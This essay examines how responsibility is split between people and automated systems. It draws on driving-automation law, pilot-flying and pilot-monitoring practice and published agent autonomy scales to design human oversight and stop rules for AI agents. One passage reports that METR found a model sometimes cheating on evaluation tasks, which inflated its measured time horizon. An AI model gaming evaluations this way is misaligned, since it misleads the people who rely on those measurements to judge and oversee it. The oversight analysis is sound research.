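The prototype was designed to be more automated than a Level 2 system, but the prosecution didn't depend on its SAE level. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the general criminal law applies to people who do such a job recklessly. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury heard the argument that Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, or decided how much of the blame for Herzberg's death belonged to the company.

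In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

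Florida's rule that the system is the operator didn't apply to McGee, because it covers only automated driving systems and Autopilot is Level 2. He was the driver, and he admitted he had been inattentive. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had led them to trust it too much.

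In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury's reasoning fits the role-based view well. McGee had the duty to supervise and neglected it, so most of the fault was his. Tesla had designed that duty and was responsible for whether the car and the marketing made it harder to perform. A manufacturer can't count on the Level 2 label to pass all of its liability to the driver. One verdict doesn't bind other courts, though, and another jury might have given more weight to McGee's use of the accelerator. In Vasquez's case, criminal law had no comparable way to assign a company one-third of the fault, because prosecutors either charge a party or don't.

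### Where role-based law fails

The handover is the weakest point, because each party may believe the other is driving. The laws place the legal handover at different moments. In Germany, the driver remains the driver throughout and is at fault once her delay in taking over becomes culpable. In Britain, responsibility for the driving returns to the user when the transition period ends. Under the American uniform act, the provider is the driver until a person ends the automated driving, so the provider remains the driver if nobody answers a request to take over.

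The British rule is the easiest to apply, since a recording can show when the period ended. But it can be harsh on a slow user, who becomes responsible then even if she doesn't yet understand the traffic. The uniform act avoids this but gives a user less reason to respond. Germany's test can take account of what a particular person faced, but she can't know beforehand how long she has. For everyday driving, a fixed period seems better, provided the regulator sets it for slow users rather than average ones.

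The duty is harder to apply when there is no takeover request, because the German driver must notice obvious circumstances while exercising her right to look away. Someone reading a book would notice a burst tyre but not a missing lane marking. The test has to be what a driver who was permissibly looking away would have noticed. If a court used a driver who was watching the road as the standard, it would take back the right that section 1b gives her.

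Legislators can also impose duties that hardly anyone can perform, most clearly the duty to supervise a reliable system for hours. Threatening drivers with punishment does little to restore their attention. Vasquez's conviction may have warned other test drivers not to stream television, but a second person in the car or effective monitoring would probably have done more to protect Herzberg. China's requirement to monitor drivers' readiness is a step toward such monitoring. It can help detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but it can't give an alert driver more time to react.

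A statute can assign a duty to something that cannot be held responsible for it, as Florida's does. A legislature that no longer treats a person as the driver should name the company that takes on that role, as Britain and the uniform act do.

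## Pilot flying and pilot monitoring: dividing supervision between two people

At Level 2, one driver supervises the system, while in an airliner two pilots share that job. The pilot flying is responsible for where the aircraft goes, and the pilot monitoring checks both the aircraft and the other pilot's work. Both are qualified to fly, so ability doesn't determine who gets which role.

### What each pilot does

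The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the roles in two current guides, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) and *Flightpath Management* (2022). The guides are advisory, but a federal regulation, the FAA's *Pilot monitoring* (2024), requires any airline pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

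The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and speed and avoids distractions. The pilot monitoring compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, keeps track of instructions from air traffic control, and handles other jobs, such as messages to the airline. The 2017 guide makes the pilot monitoring responsible for watching the flight path, while the 2022 guide makes both pilots responsible. This change is sensible because the pilot flying should still check their own work when someone else is checking it too.

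The FAA used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". It changed the term to "pilot monitoring" in *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), reasoning that a pilot's title should describe what the pilot is doing. Accident data and studies of crews had shown how important monitoring was, and the old name suggested someone with nothing to do. Calling a team's second supervisor the "backup" gives the same wrong impression.

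The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on. The FAA says she is "always controlling the airplane", whichever automatic systems are in use. Suppose she reprograms the flight computer and expects a level right turn, but the aircraft starts to roll left and climb. She disconnects the autopilot and returns to the intended path by hand. The FAA warns that an airline whose policies cover only how to use the automation may end up treating the automation as responsible for the flight path.

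This is much like Level 2, except that someone also supervises the supervisor.

### Swapping roles

The captain is in command for the whole flight but doesn't always fly the aircraft. According to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, the captain decides before each flight which pilot will fly all or part of it. Pilots commonly take turns, so a first officer might fly the outward trip while the captain monitors, and they swap roles on the way home.

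The two pilots can also swap roles in flight. If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, such as work out where to divert, she should hand over control and become the pilot monitoring. She assigns the role aloud, the other pilot accepts it aloud, and they briefly review the aircraft's state. *Crew Resource Management for AI Pairing* (Schwab, 2026) describes other FAA guidance that adds a third step, in which the first pilot confirms the transfer. One pilot says "you have the controls", the other replies "I have the controls", and the first repeats "you have the controls".

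This is to ensure that exactly one pilot is flying at any moment and that both pilots know who it is. In 1990 an airliner taxied onto an active runway in Detroit in poor visibility, and another aircraft hit it while taking off. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) reports that one probable cause was a "virtual reversal of roles" between the pilots of the first aircraft, which led to their failure to stop. The airport's poor signs, markings and lighting also contributed.

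### When something looks wrong

The pilot monitoring responds to a problem in up to three steps:

1. **Call out the deviation.** If the aircraft is slightly too high on its approach, the pilot monitoring says "one dot high", which refers to a mark on the instrument. The pilot flying should answer "correcting" and then correct it.
2. **Suggest what to do.** For example, the pilot monitoring might propose giving up the approach and trying again.
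3. **Take control.** If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges in a row, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around", takes over and climbs away from the runway.

The FAA advises airlines to decide in advance how large a deviation requires a callout, what the pilot monitoring should say and when to take over. The two-challenge rule is useful because the pilot monitoring doesn't have to work out whether a silent colleague is ill, distracted or in disagreement.

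### How well monitoring works

The NTSB conducted major investigations of 75 of the 293 American airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in 37. Its 1994 study of those 37 accidents identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the accidents (84%). In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB considered the unchallenged error a cause of the accident.

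The sample leaves out the flights on which a pilot caught an error and nothing happened, so 84% isn't the rate at which monitoring fails. The records also couldn't show whether a pilot had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and said nothing.

In the study, pilots failed to challenge 28 of the 51 poor tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach, but only 11 of the 73 mistakes in following procedures. Most of the unchallenged decisions were failures to act. The NTSB suggests that these are hard for a first officer to challenge because there is no clear moment to speak up and questioning a decision can seem like questioning the captain's authority. In one accident, the captain didn't relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport, and the first officer didn't voice his concern soon enough.

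The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this, but it cited a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the aircraft themselves. A captain who is monitoring may therefore have more attention for decisions and find it easier to challenge the other pilot.

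For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights and noted every deviation from the airlines' procedures, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, and crews corrected only 18% of them.

| | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| All deviations | 18% |
| Deviations in flying and operating the aircraft | 35% |
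| Deviations in using checklists | 14% |
| Deviations in monitoring | 6% |
| Flying first officer's deviations, caught by the monitoring captain | 27.9% |
| Flying captain's deviations, caught by the monitoring first officer | 12.1% |

These figures make crews look worse than they were. Dismukes and Berman think pilots deviated on well under 1% of opportunities, and in a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence. They cite an earlier audit of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which crews caught 63%. Only one person observed each flight in Dismukes and Berman's study, so nobody could check the observer's counts. The flights took place between 2005 and 2008, so they can't show how well crews monitor under current rules and training.

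The monitoring role is supposed to be independent of rank, but captains caught more than twice as large a share of their colleagues' deviations as first officers did. First officers may have noticed less or spoken up less, and the data don't show which.

Defined triggers didn't always work either. Eleven approaches were unstable, with the aircraft's speed, path or settings outside the airline's limits. Eight were still unstable at the last checkpoint, where the pilots should have abandoned the landing but continued. Monitoring pilots had left out required callouts. All eight aircraft stabilised before landing, one of them at only 200 feet above the ground.

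A second pilot is little help when both pilots make the same mistake. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual instead of automatic. The pilots missed the setting during their preparations and on two checklists. When a warning sounded for low cabin pressure, they apparently mistook it for a different warning and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying for three hours, until the engines ran out of fuel and it crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

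An FAA advisory committee, ACT ARC, names three later accidents as prime examples of poor monitoring: Colgan Air 3407, Asiana 214 and Air France 447, which Elish uses to show how pilots absorb blame. The committee also faults airlines' procedures and training. Monitoring for rare errors is as hard for pilots as it is for drivers, and the FAA notes that pilots often don't realise when their monitoring has got worse. One airline's procedures made monitoring harder by requiring a passenger announcement at 10,000 feet, which took one pilot's attention away just when new instructions were likely to arrive. The airline dropped the requirement.

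### Two people supervising one agent

Several writers have applied cockpit practice to AI agents, usually by dividing the work between one person and the agent. Schwab advises developers to state who is drafting and who is deciding, and to have the agent repeat an instruction before acting on it. If a developer asks for a new login check only on the administrators' pages and the agent replies that it will change the check throughout the service, the developer can correct it before any code changes. *The AI Pilot in Command* casts the person as the commander and the agents as the crew.

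The FAA's treatment of the autopilot suggests that an agent is more like an autopilot than a pilot, because it can do much of the work but can't be held accountable for the result. The person who directs the agent is the pilot flying and remains responsible while it runs. A second person can then be the pilot monitoring. *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (Schwab, 2026) comes close to this idea by contrasting aviation's paired duties and handovers with a lone developer supervising several agents. The arrangement below is inferred from cockpit practice and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

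| In the cockpit | With an agent |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot flying is responsible for the flight path, with the autopilot on or off | A director sets the task and is responsible for what the agent does |
| The pilot monitoring checks the flight path and the other pilot | A checker compares the agent's actions, and the director's approvals, with the agreed plan |
| The airline defines which deviations require a callout | The team writes down which events require a challenge or a stop |
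| The pilot monitoring takes control after two unanswered challenges | The checker stops the agent after two unanswered challenges, or immediately if the harm would be hard to undo |
| Pilots hand over aloud and describe the state of the aircraft | The director hands over explicitly and lists what is running, what she has approved and what is still waiting |

Suppose a company uses an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The director approves a plan that covers only the customer table. The checker has to stop the agent if it changes any other table, tries to delete more than 50 records at once, prepares to email a customer, or hasn't passed a trial run by 3 p.m. The deadline gives the checker a definite moment to speak up about something that hasn't happened, which first officers often lacked.

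The checker needs the authority to stop the agent without asking the director, even if the director is his manager. The low catch rate among first officers suggests written permission may not be enough. The company could also make clear that a mistaken stop won't count against him, and have senior staff take their turn as checker.

The unstable approaches suggest that some triggers shouldn't depend on the checker. For example, software can hold a deletion of more than 50 records until the checker releases it, so the deletion doesn't go ahead if he is distracted or reluctant to interrupt. Dismukes and Berman found that crews caught 14 of 18 mistakes in setting the autopilot's controls, but only one of 113 omitted cross-checks. They suggest that pilots may catch more of the errors that are easy to see or likely to cause trouble. A paused deletion on the screen is much easier to notice than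 one unusual line in a long log.

A second person is expensive and may catch less than half of what the director misses. Adding one therefore makes most sense for work where a single mistake could do serious harm, such as changes to payments or patient records.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Two pilots have similar training and see the same instruments, so the pilot monitoring knows what a normal approach looks like. The person checking an agent may see only the agent's own summary, and may not know enough about databases to recognise a dangerous command. Under the human oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), organisations should specify who the overseers are and what skills they need. In its air traffic control example, the overseers may be experienced controllers who also have technical training. A company should give the checker the agent's actual actions and choose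 someone who can understand them. It may also help if the checker has some sources of information the director doesn't use, because two people can share a misunderstanding, as the Helios pilots did.

Speed is a bigger problem. A pilot monitoring an approach often has several seconds to make a callout and hear the reply. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions a minute and the checker needs 10 seconds to read each one (invented figures). He can read six a minute, so after 10 minutes he is 240 actions behind, and any challenge he makes may concern an action taken minutes earlier. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after doing something irreversible is notifying people, and they no longer have control.

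Slowing the agent until the checker can read everything would remove much of the reason for using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in long tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. In the customer records example, the agent could propose merges freely in a copy of the database, and the checker would review them before any were applied to the real one.

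Another AI model could monitor the agent, reading as fast as the agent acts. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues preferred to have machines monitor people, and *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models as the pilot monitoring while a human keeps control of the flight path. However, the simulated human only gives an instruction at the start, so the test can't show whether a model would challenge a pilot's mistake. Two similar models may also share blind spots, and a person would still be responsible for what both missed.

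Stopping an agent safely can also be harder than breaking off a landing. Going around is a standard manoeuvre, and the pilot who takes control can fly it. An agent that stops halfway through merging records may leave some customers with two accounts and others with none, and the checker may be unable to finish the job by hand. The team should therefore decide beforehand how to stop safely, for example by restoring the last complete copy of the records, as the designers of a Level 4 vehicle have to plan how it will reach a minimal risk condition.

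*ParallelPilot* (2026) adapts ideas from human supervision for developers running several coding agents at once, but notes that supervising people also involves relationships and mutual accountability. A first officer who has flown with a captain before may recognise when that captain is tired or unsure. In Dismukes and Berman's study, crews on their first day together made about 19 deviations per flight, compared with 14 for other crews. A director and a checker can get to know each other like this, but neither can count on knowing an agent as well, because its underlying model may change with the next update.

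## What existing agent scales measure

A company that puts a director and a checker in charge of an agent has to settle their duties before the agent starts. A published scale could save it some of that work, but many scales grade what an agent can do, and several mix this up with what people have to do. Five questions, based on what J3016 records about a driving feature, help to tell them apart:

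1. Does the level apply to a model, to a product built on the model, or to one mode of the product (a setting that fixes which actions run without a person's approval)?
2. Who does the work?
3. Who checks it as it proceeds?
4. Who must respond to failure?
5. Does the scale state a domain, meaning the tasks, tools and data for which the level holds?

If a developer replaces an agent's model with a better one and changes nothing else, the agent's capability rating should go up, but its role-based level should stay the same because the person still has the same job. If the developer instead lets the agent send emails without approval, the person's role changes but the agent is no more capable than before.

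### Levels named for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the clearest role-based scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and names each level after what the user does. The user is whoever makes the request, whether a person or another agent.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its environment. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

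To illustrate this, they keep almost everything about an agent fixed. It has a model that can operate a computer, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and a computer that it shares with the user. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. Only the user's role changes:

| Level and role | What happens to the request | Control the user must have |
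| --- | --- | --- |
| L1: Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code. | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| L2: Collaborator | They share out the work. The agent reads reports, while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3: Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the research, and asks the user which literature to explore further. | The user can give detailed feedback, not just approval |
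| L4: Approver | The agent does the research and asks only for such things as passwords and confirmation of the report's format. | The user approves consequential actions and can set conditions for approval |
| L5: Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log. | An emergency off-switch |

The example shows convincingly that a model doesn't determine its user's job. But it is a thought experiment, so it can't show that the agent would do the research well at every level. An agent that can't recover from its own mistakes can still be L5, but nobody should rely on it.

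In June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4 as examples. They gave each product a single level, but a product that lets its user choose between approving every command and letting them all run without approval would need more than one.

### Who deals with failure?

Feng and colleagues partly answer this. An L2 user can take over if the agent searches in circles or invents references. An L3 user may not be able to take over, but can pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps. An L4 agent turns to the user when it can't resolve a problem. An L5 agent keeps trying or finds a way around the problem, and the user can only switch it off.

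These arrangements work best for failures that somebody notices. Suppose an L4 agent misreads a column of employment figures and writes a confident report. The agent hasn't detected a problem, so it doesn't consult the user, and her role doesn't require her to check its work along the way. The level leaves it unclear whether she should have caught the mistake. The SAE levels are clearer, since they require a driver at Level 2 to watch for such errors but don't require this of a fallback-ready user at Level 3.

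The levels also don't specify what an L4 agent must do if nobody answers. In the running example, the agent drops an analysis tool if the user won't provide a key for it, which is a sensible fallback for a research report. An agent halfway through moving a company's customer records may have no such option. For L5, Feng and colleagues list what should happen after someone uses the off-switch as an open question.

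The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which also draws on the driving levels, does include a handover. At its third level, an agent has full autonomy in some conditions and decides when to transfer control back to a person. This resembles a request to intervene, and it also depends on the system detecting its own failure.

### Testing for a level

Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more direct help in later rounds until it reaches that rate. Its level depends on how much help it needed.

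This makes the level partly a measure of capability. Suppose a developer designs an L4 agent, and it gets stuck on one task in five. With a better model it never gets stuck, so it tests as L5 on tasks that need no approvals, even though the product's approval settings and the instructions given to the user haven't changed. The test is a good measure of how much help an agent needs, but it does a poor job of showing what the designers expect of the user.

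Their proposed certificates are closer to J3016. A developer would submit evidence that an agent operates at a certain level "and no higher", and an outside body would test the claim before issuing a certificate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. This effectively adds a domain, which the levels lack.

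### Measuring what an agent can do

The strongest case for a capability measure is the task-completion time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

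METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can act on its own. When agents complete a task, they typically do so several times faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow tenfold in a year.

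A buyer can use a capability scale to judge whether an agent is likely to manage the job at all. Two products may have the same role label because both make the user an approver, but if one can handle week-long programming tasks and the other struggles after an hour, the second will interrupt her far more often or give her worse work.

A regulator has reason to want the time-horizon figure because a company can change a user's role by changing a setting, while the model's abilities stay the same. Feng and colleagues describe an L4 agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks to approve. It is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs no click, but a rule that applied only from L5 up would miss it. The trend in time horizons also gives a regulator some warning of what the next models may do, which a list of roles can't provide.

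OpenAI has a looser capability scale. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. An AI at the last stage could do the work of an organisation. The stages describe where OpenAI hopes its technology is going, and a buyer couldn't use them to compare two agents. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds instead. To reach its second level, an agent must be able to use at least three tools, with a success rate of at least 60% when conditions change slightly.

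### How far to trust the number

A time horizon can depend heavily on how the evaluators score the tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated:

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. In March, METR (2026) also estimated that reasonable alternatives to its statistical model would lower recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

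Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

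The tasks also suit AI better than much real work does, because most have clear instructions and a result that software can check. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

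These are reasons to read the time horizon with its error margins and to ask about the particular job. A more basic limit is that even an exact time horizon doesn't show whether the user is responsible for finding the agent's failures. An agent that succeeds at half of all week-long tasks fails at the other half, and somebody has to find out which half a given task falls into. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

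### Scales that combine ability and role

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to define and test agents, groups autonomy scales by whether they describe the agent's task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role.

The same word can mean opposite things depending on whether a scale names the AI's role or the user's. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines Level 2 as "AI as a consultant", where the AI helps when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, Level 3 is "user as a consultant", where the agent leads the work and asks the person for advice. A contract for a "consultant-level agent" could therefore mean either.

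Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate capability and autonomy separately. Their capability levels compare an AI with people. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can reach a given level on one narrow task or across most mental work. Their autonomy levels run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent.

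They hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels but does not determine which level people should use. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, for example, someone learning to drive would still need a car she drove herself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of artificial general intelligence, credits them with stating exactly how autonomy fits into their scheme. It also finds that the link between human percentiles and levels needs more detail.

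Their autonomy scale still partly measures capability. An AI at the top level is supposed to act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when necessary. Morris and colleagues expect this to become likely only once AI matches the top 1% of skilled adults at most mental tasks. Yet Feng and colleagues put Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, at the top of their own scale because it runs without a user's help. Little can go wrong in a game, so Voyager can run unattended, like the airport shuttle on its enclosed track.

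Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted their autonomy scale from the SAE levels. They use "principal" for whoever directs the agent:

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.0 | Only what the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 | One automated task | Directly oversees the other tasks |
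| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

The range of tasks and the principal's duty don't always change together. An agent that only files receipts, every night with nobody watching, would be A.1, near the bottom of the scale. An agent that arranges all of a company's travel while an employee watches every step fits A.4 or A.5 by its tasks but A.2 by the employee's duty. J3016 avoids this problem by keeping the size of the domain separate from the role.

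The numbers also don't correspond to the SAE driving levels. A.2 combines staying engaged with being ready to take over, which J3016 separates into Levels 2 and 3. At A.4 the principal has to deal with aberrant behaviour, whereas a Level 4 driving system performs its own fallback, so someone who knows the SAE levels could easily expect too much of an A.4 agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separately grade three other properties of an agent: the complexity of its goals, the generality of its skills, and how much it can affect its environment. The last grade is useful because the same model can do far more harm with some tools than with others. They classify environments as simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. An agent that pays invoices directly from a bank account doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, even though it needs careful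 oversight.

Two further scales differ in how closely they follow the person's role. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on decreasing input from the user and decreasing code from the developer. The two don't always decrease together, since a fixed script needs a lot of code but no user. A scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, classifies systems only by who authorises actions. The system may just make recommendations, act if a person approves, act unless a person stops it, or act alone.

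### Using a role to set a risk tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to rate risk, a use that J3016 warns against for its own levels. It treats L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. It also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve other dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any of these dimensions, or a level of L5, puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers.

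Their illustrative scores show that the role is a poor guide to risk:

| Kind of agent | Level | Average score | Highest score | Risk tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision support, such as clinical advice | L1–L2 | 1.42 | 3, for sensitive data | High |
| Transactions, such as purchasing | L3 | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |

The decision support system is in the higher tier even though its user makes every decision. Using the twelve scores without the level would not change the tier of any of the seven kinds of agent that Liu and colleagues assess. One of the twelve scores already measures human supervision, so the level adds little.

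ARC's example purchasing agent gets a 1 for its authority to act, a score meant for agents that only read or advise. Its full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would move it to the highest tier. A company using ARC should therefore score its own agent instead of relying on the example for its type. It should also record the user's role separately, because a "medium risk" rating doesn't specify what the user has to do.

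### The answers side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main scales, with J3016 for comparison.

| Scale | What it applies to | Who does the work | Who checks it | Who responds to failure | Is a domain stated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J3016 | Feature | Driver, system or both | Driver up to Level 2, then system | Driver, fallback-ready user or system | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Agent, usually a whole product | User and agent, in shares that vary by level | User at L1 and L2, partly at L3; unclear at L4 | Mostly the user, if someone notices; agent at L5 | Only in the proposed certificates |
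| METR's time horizon | Model with its supporting software | Agent | Not covered | Not covered | Type of task only |
| OpenAI's stages | AI in general | AI, increasingly | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels | A way of using AI | Person and AI, in shares that vary by level | Person at low levels; unclear higher up | Not covered | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels | Agent | Agent, for a growing range of tasks | Principal, except at A.5 | Principal at A.2 and A.4 | Only as "certain circumstances" at A.4 |
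| OECD | System | Person or system | Person, by approving or stopping actions | Not covered, beyond stopping the system | No |
| ARC | Deployed agent | Depends on the level from Feng and colleagues | One score for supervision | Not assigned to anyone | Partly, through scores for data and system access |

The most common gap in these scales is the response to failure. Several scales let someone stop an agent, but none assigns the job of finding errors the agent hasn't reported or repairing half-finished work. They also don't specify how long a person has to respond, or what state the agent must leave things in if that person doesn't.

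Scales also tend to count approval as checking. A person who approves a payment has seen that one action but may know nothing about the forty steps before it. Most of these scales have no equivalent of J3016's separate entry for watching the road.

The other two gaps are easier to fill. A scale can apply to a mode instead of a product, and it can require the developer to list the tools, data and tasks for which the level holds. The draft scale in the next section does both.

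People who are left to work out their own role can get it wrong. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

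## How to write an agent scale based on roles

The scale below is a new, untested draft that applies J3016's principles to AI agents. The agent's task is to achieve a goal that someone has assigned, such as fixing a bug. Choosing the goal isn't part of the task, just as choosing the destination isn't part of the dynamic driving task.

| Category | Who does the work | Who checks it as it proceeds | Who responds to failure | The person's duty |
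| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person shares the work | Person and agent | Person | Person | Do her own part and check the agent's |
| Person approves | Agent | Person, before each action that changes something | Person | Judge each proposed action while the agent waits |
| Person supervises | Agent | Person, while the agent runs | Person | Watch the agent and correct it without waiting for an alert |
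| Person on call | Agent | System | Person | Respond to a request or an evident failure within a stated time |
| Person off duty | Agent | System | System | Nothing until the run ends |

"System" means the agent and any software that checks or restrains it. If the agent only gives advice and the person does everything herself, no category applies.

J3016 has no counterpart to "person approves", because a car can't stop and wait for approval before every turn of the wheel, whereas an agent can usually pause before each action. The approver doesn't have to watch between requests, but she has to judge each action in light of the earlier ones.

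Failure includes getting stuck, reaching the edge of the domain, and breaking something. Responding to a failure includes repairing half-finished work. A person is on call only if harm may follow when she doesn't respond, so she is off duty if the agent can wait harmlessly until she comes back.

An off-duty mode therefore needs a safe stop, the agent's equivalent of a minimal risk condition. For a coding agent, this could mean that all its changes are on a separate branch (a copy that doesn't affect the working version of the code), nothing is still running, and it has left a record of what it did. Stopping instantly isn't always safe. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over driving when its user asks, but lets a Level 4 system delay if an immediate handover would be dangerous. Similarly, an off-duty agent might have to finish or undo a database change before it stops.

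### Classify the mode in use

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the modes that determine what the underlying model, Claude, can do without asking. In Manual mode, the user approves most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Users can switch modes during a session, so one label for the whole product would often be wrong.

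A user's role can also change without her thinking about modes. When she approves a plan in Claude Code, the session leaves plan mode, and one of the approval options starts auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Someone who had never chosen a mode could approve commands one day and not see them the next, using the same model.

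### Leave out filters for single actions

Even in the Claude Code mode that skips permission checks, a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, normally still trigger a prompt or a refusal. These safeguards could prevent a disaster, but the user's job for the rest of the session stays the same. They intervene only momentarily, like automatic emergency braking, so they shouldn't affect the mode's category.

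An automatic reviewer is harder to place because it runs throughout the session. The sensors for emergency braking also run throughout a drive, so it is more useful to ask whether the developer lets the person stop doing something because the function is there. If a reviewer replaces her approvals, her role has changed, and the developer has to specify who does any of her checking that the reviewer doesn't do.

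### Ask who works, who checks and who responds

The three questions come in that order because each one matters only if the system has taken on the job in the previous question. For example, if the person has to check the work as it goes along, she is already responsible for catching failures.

Some modes give the user more than one duty. Suppose an agent can edit files freely but has to ask before running commands. If the developer expects the user to catch bad edits as they happen, the user is supervising, even though she also approves commands. The scale should classify such a mode by the most demanding duty that can arise, because the user can't know beforehand when that duty will arise.

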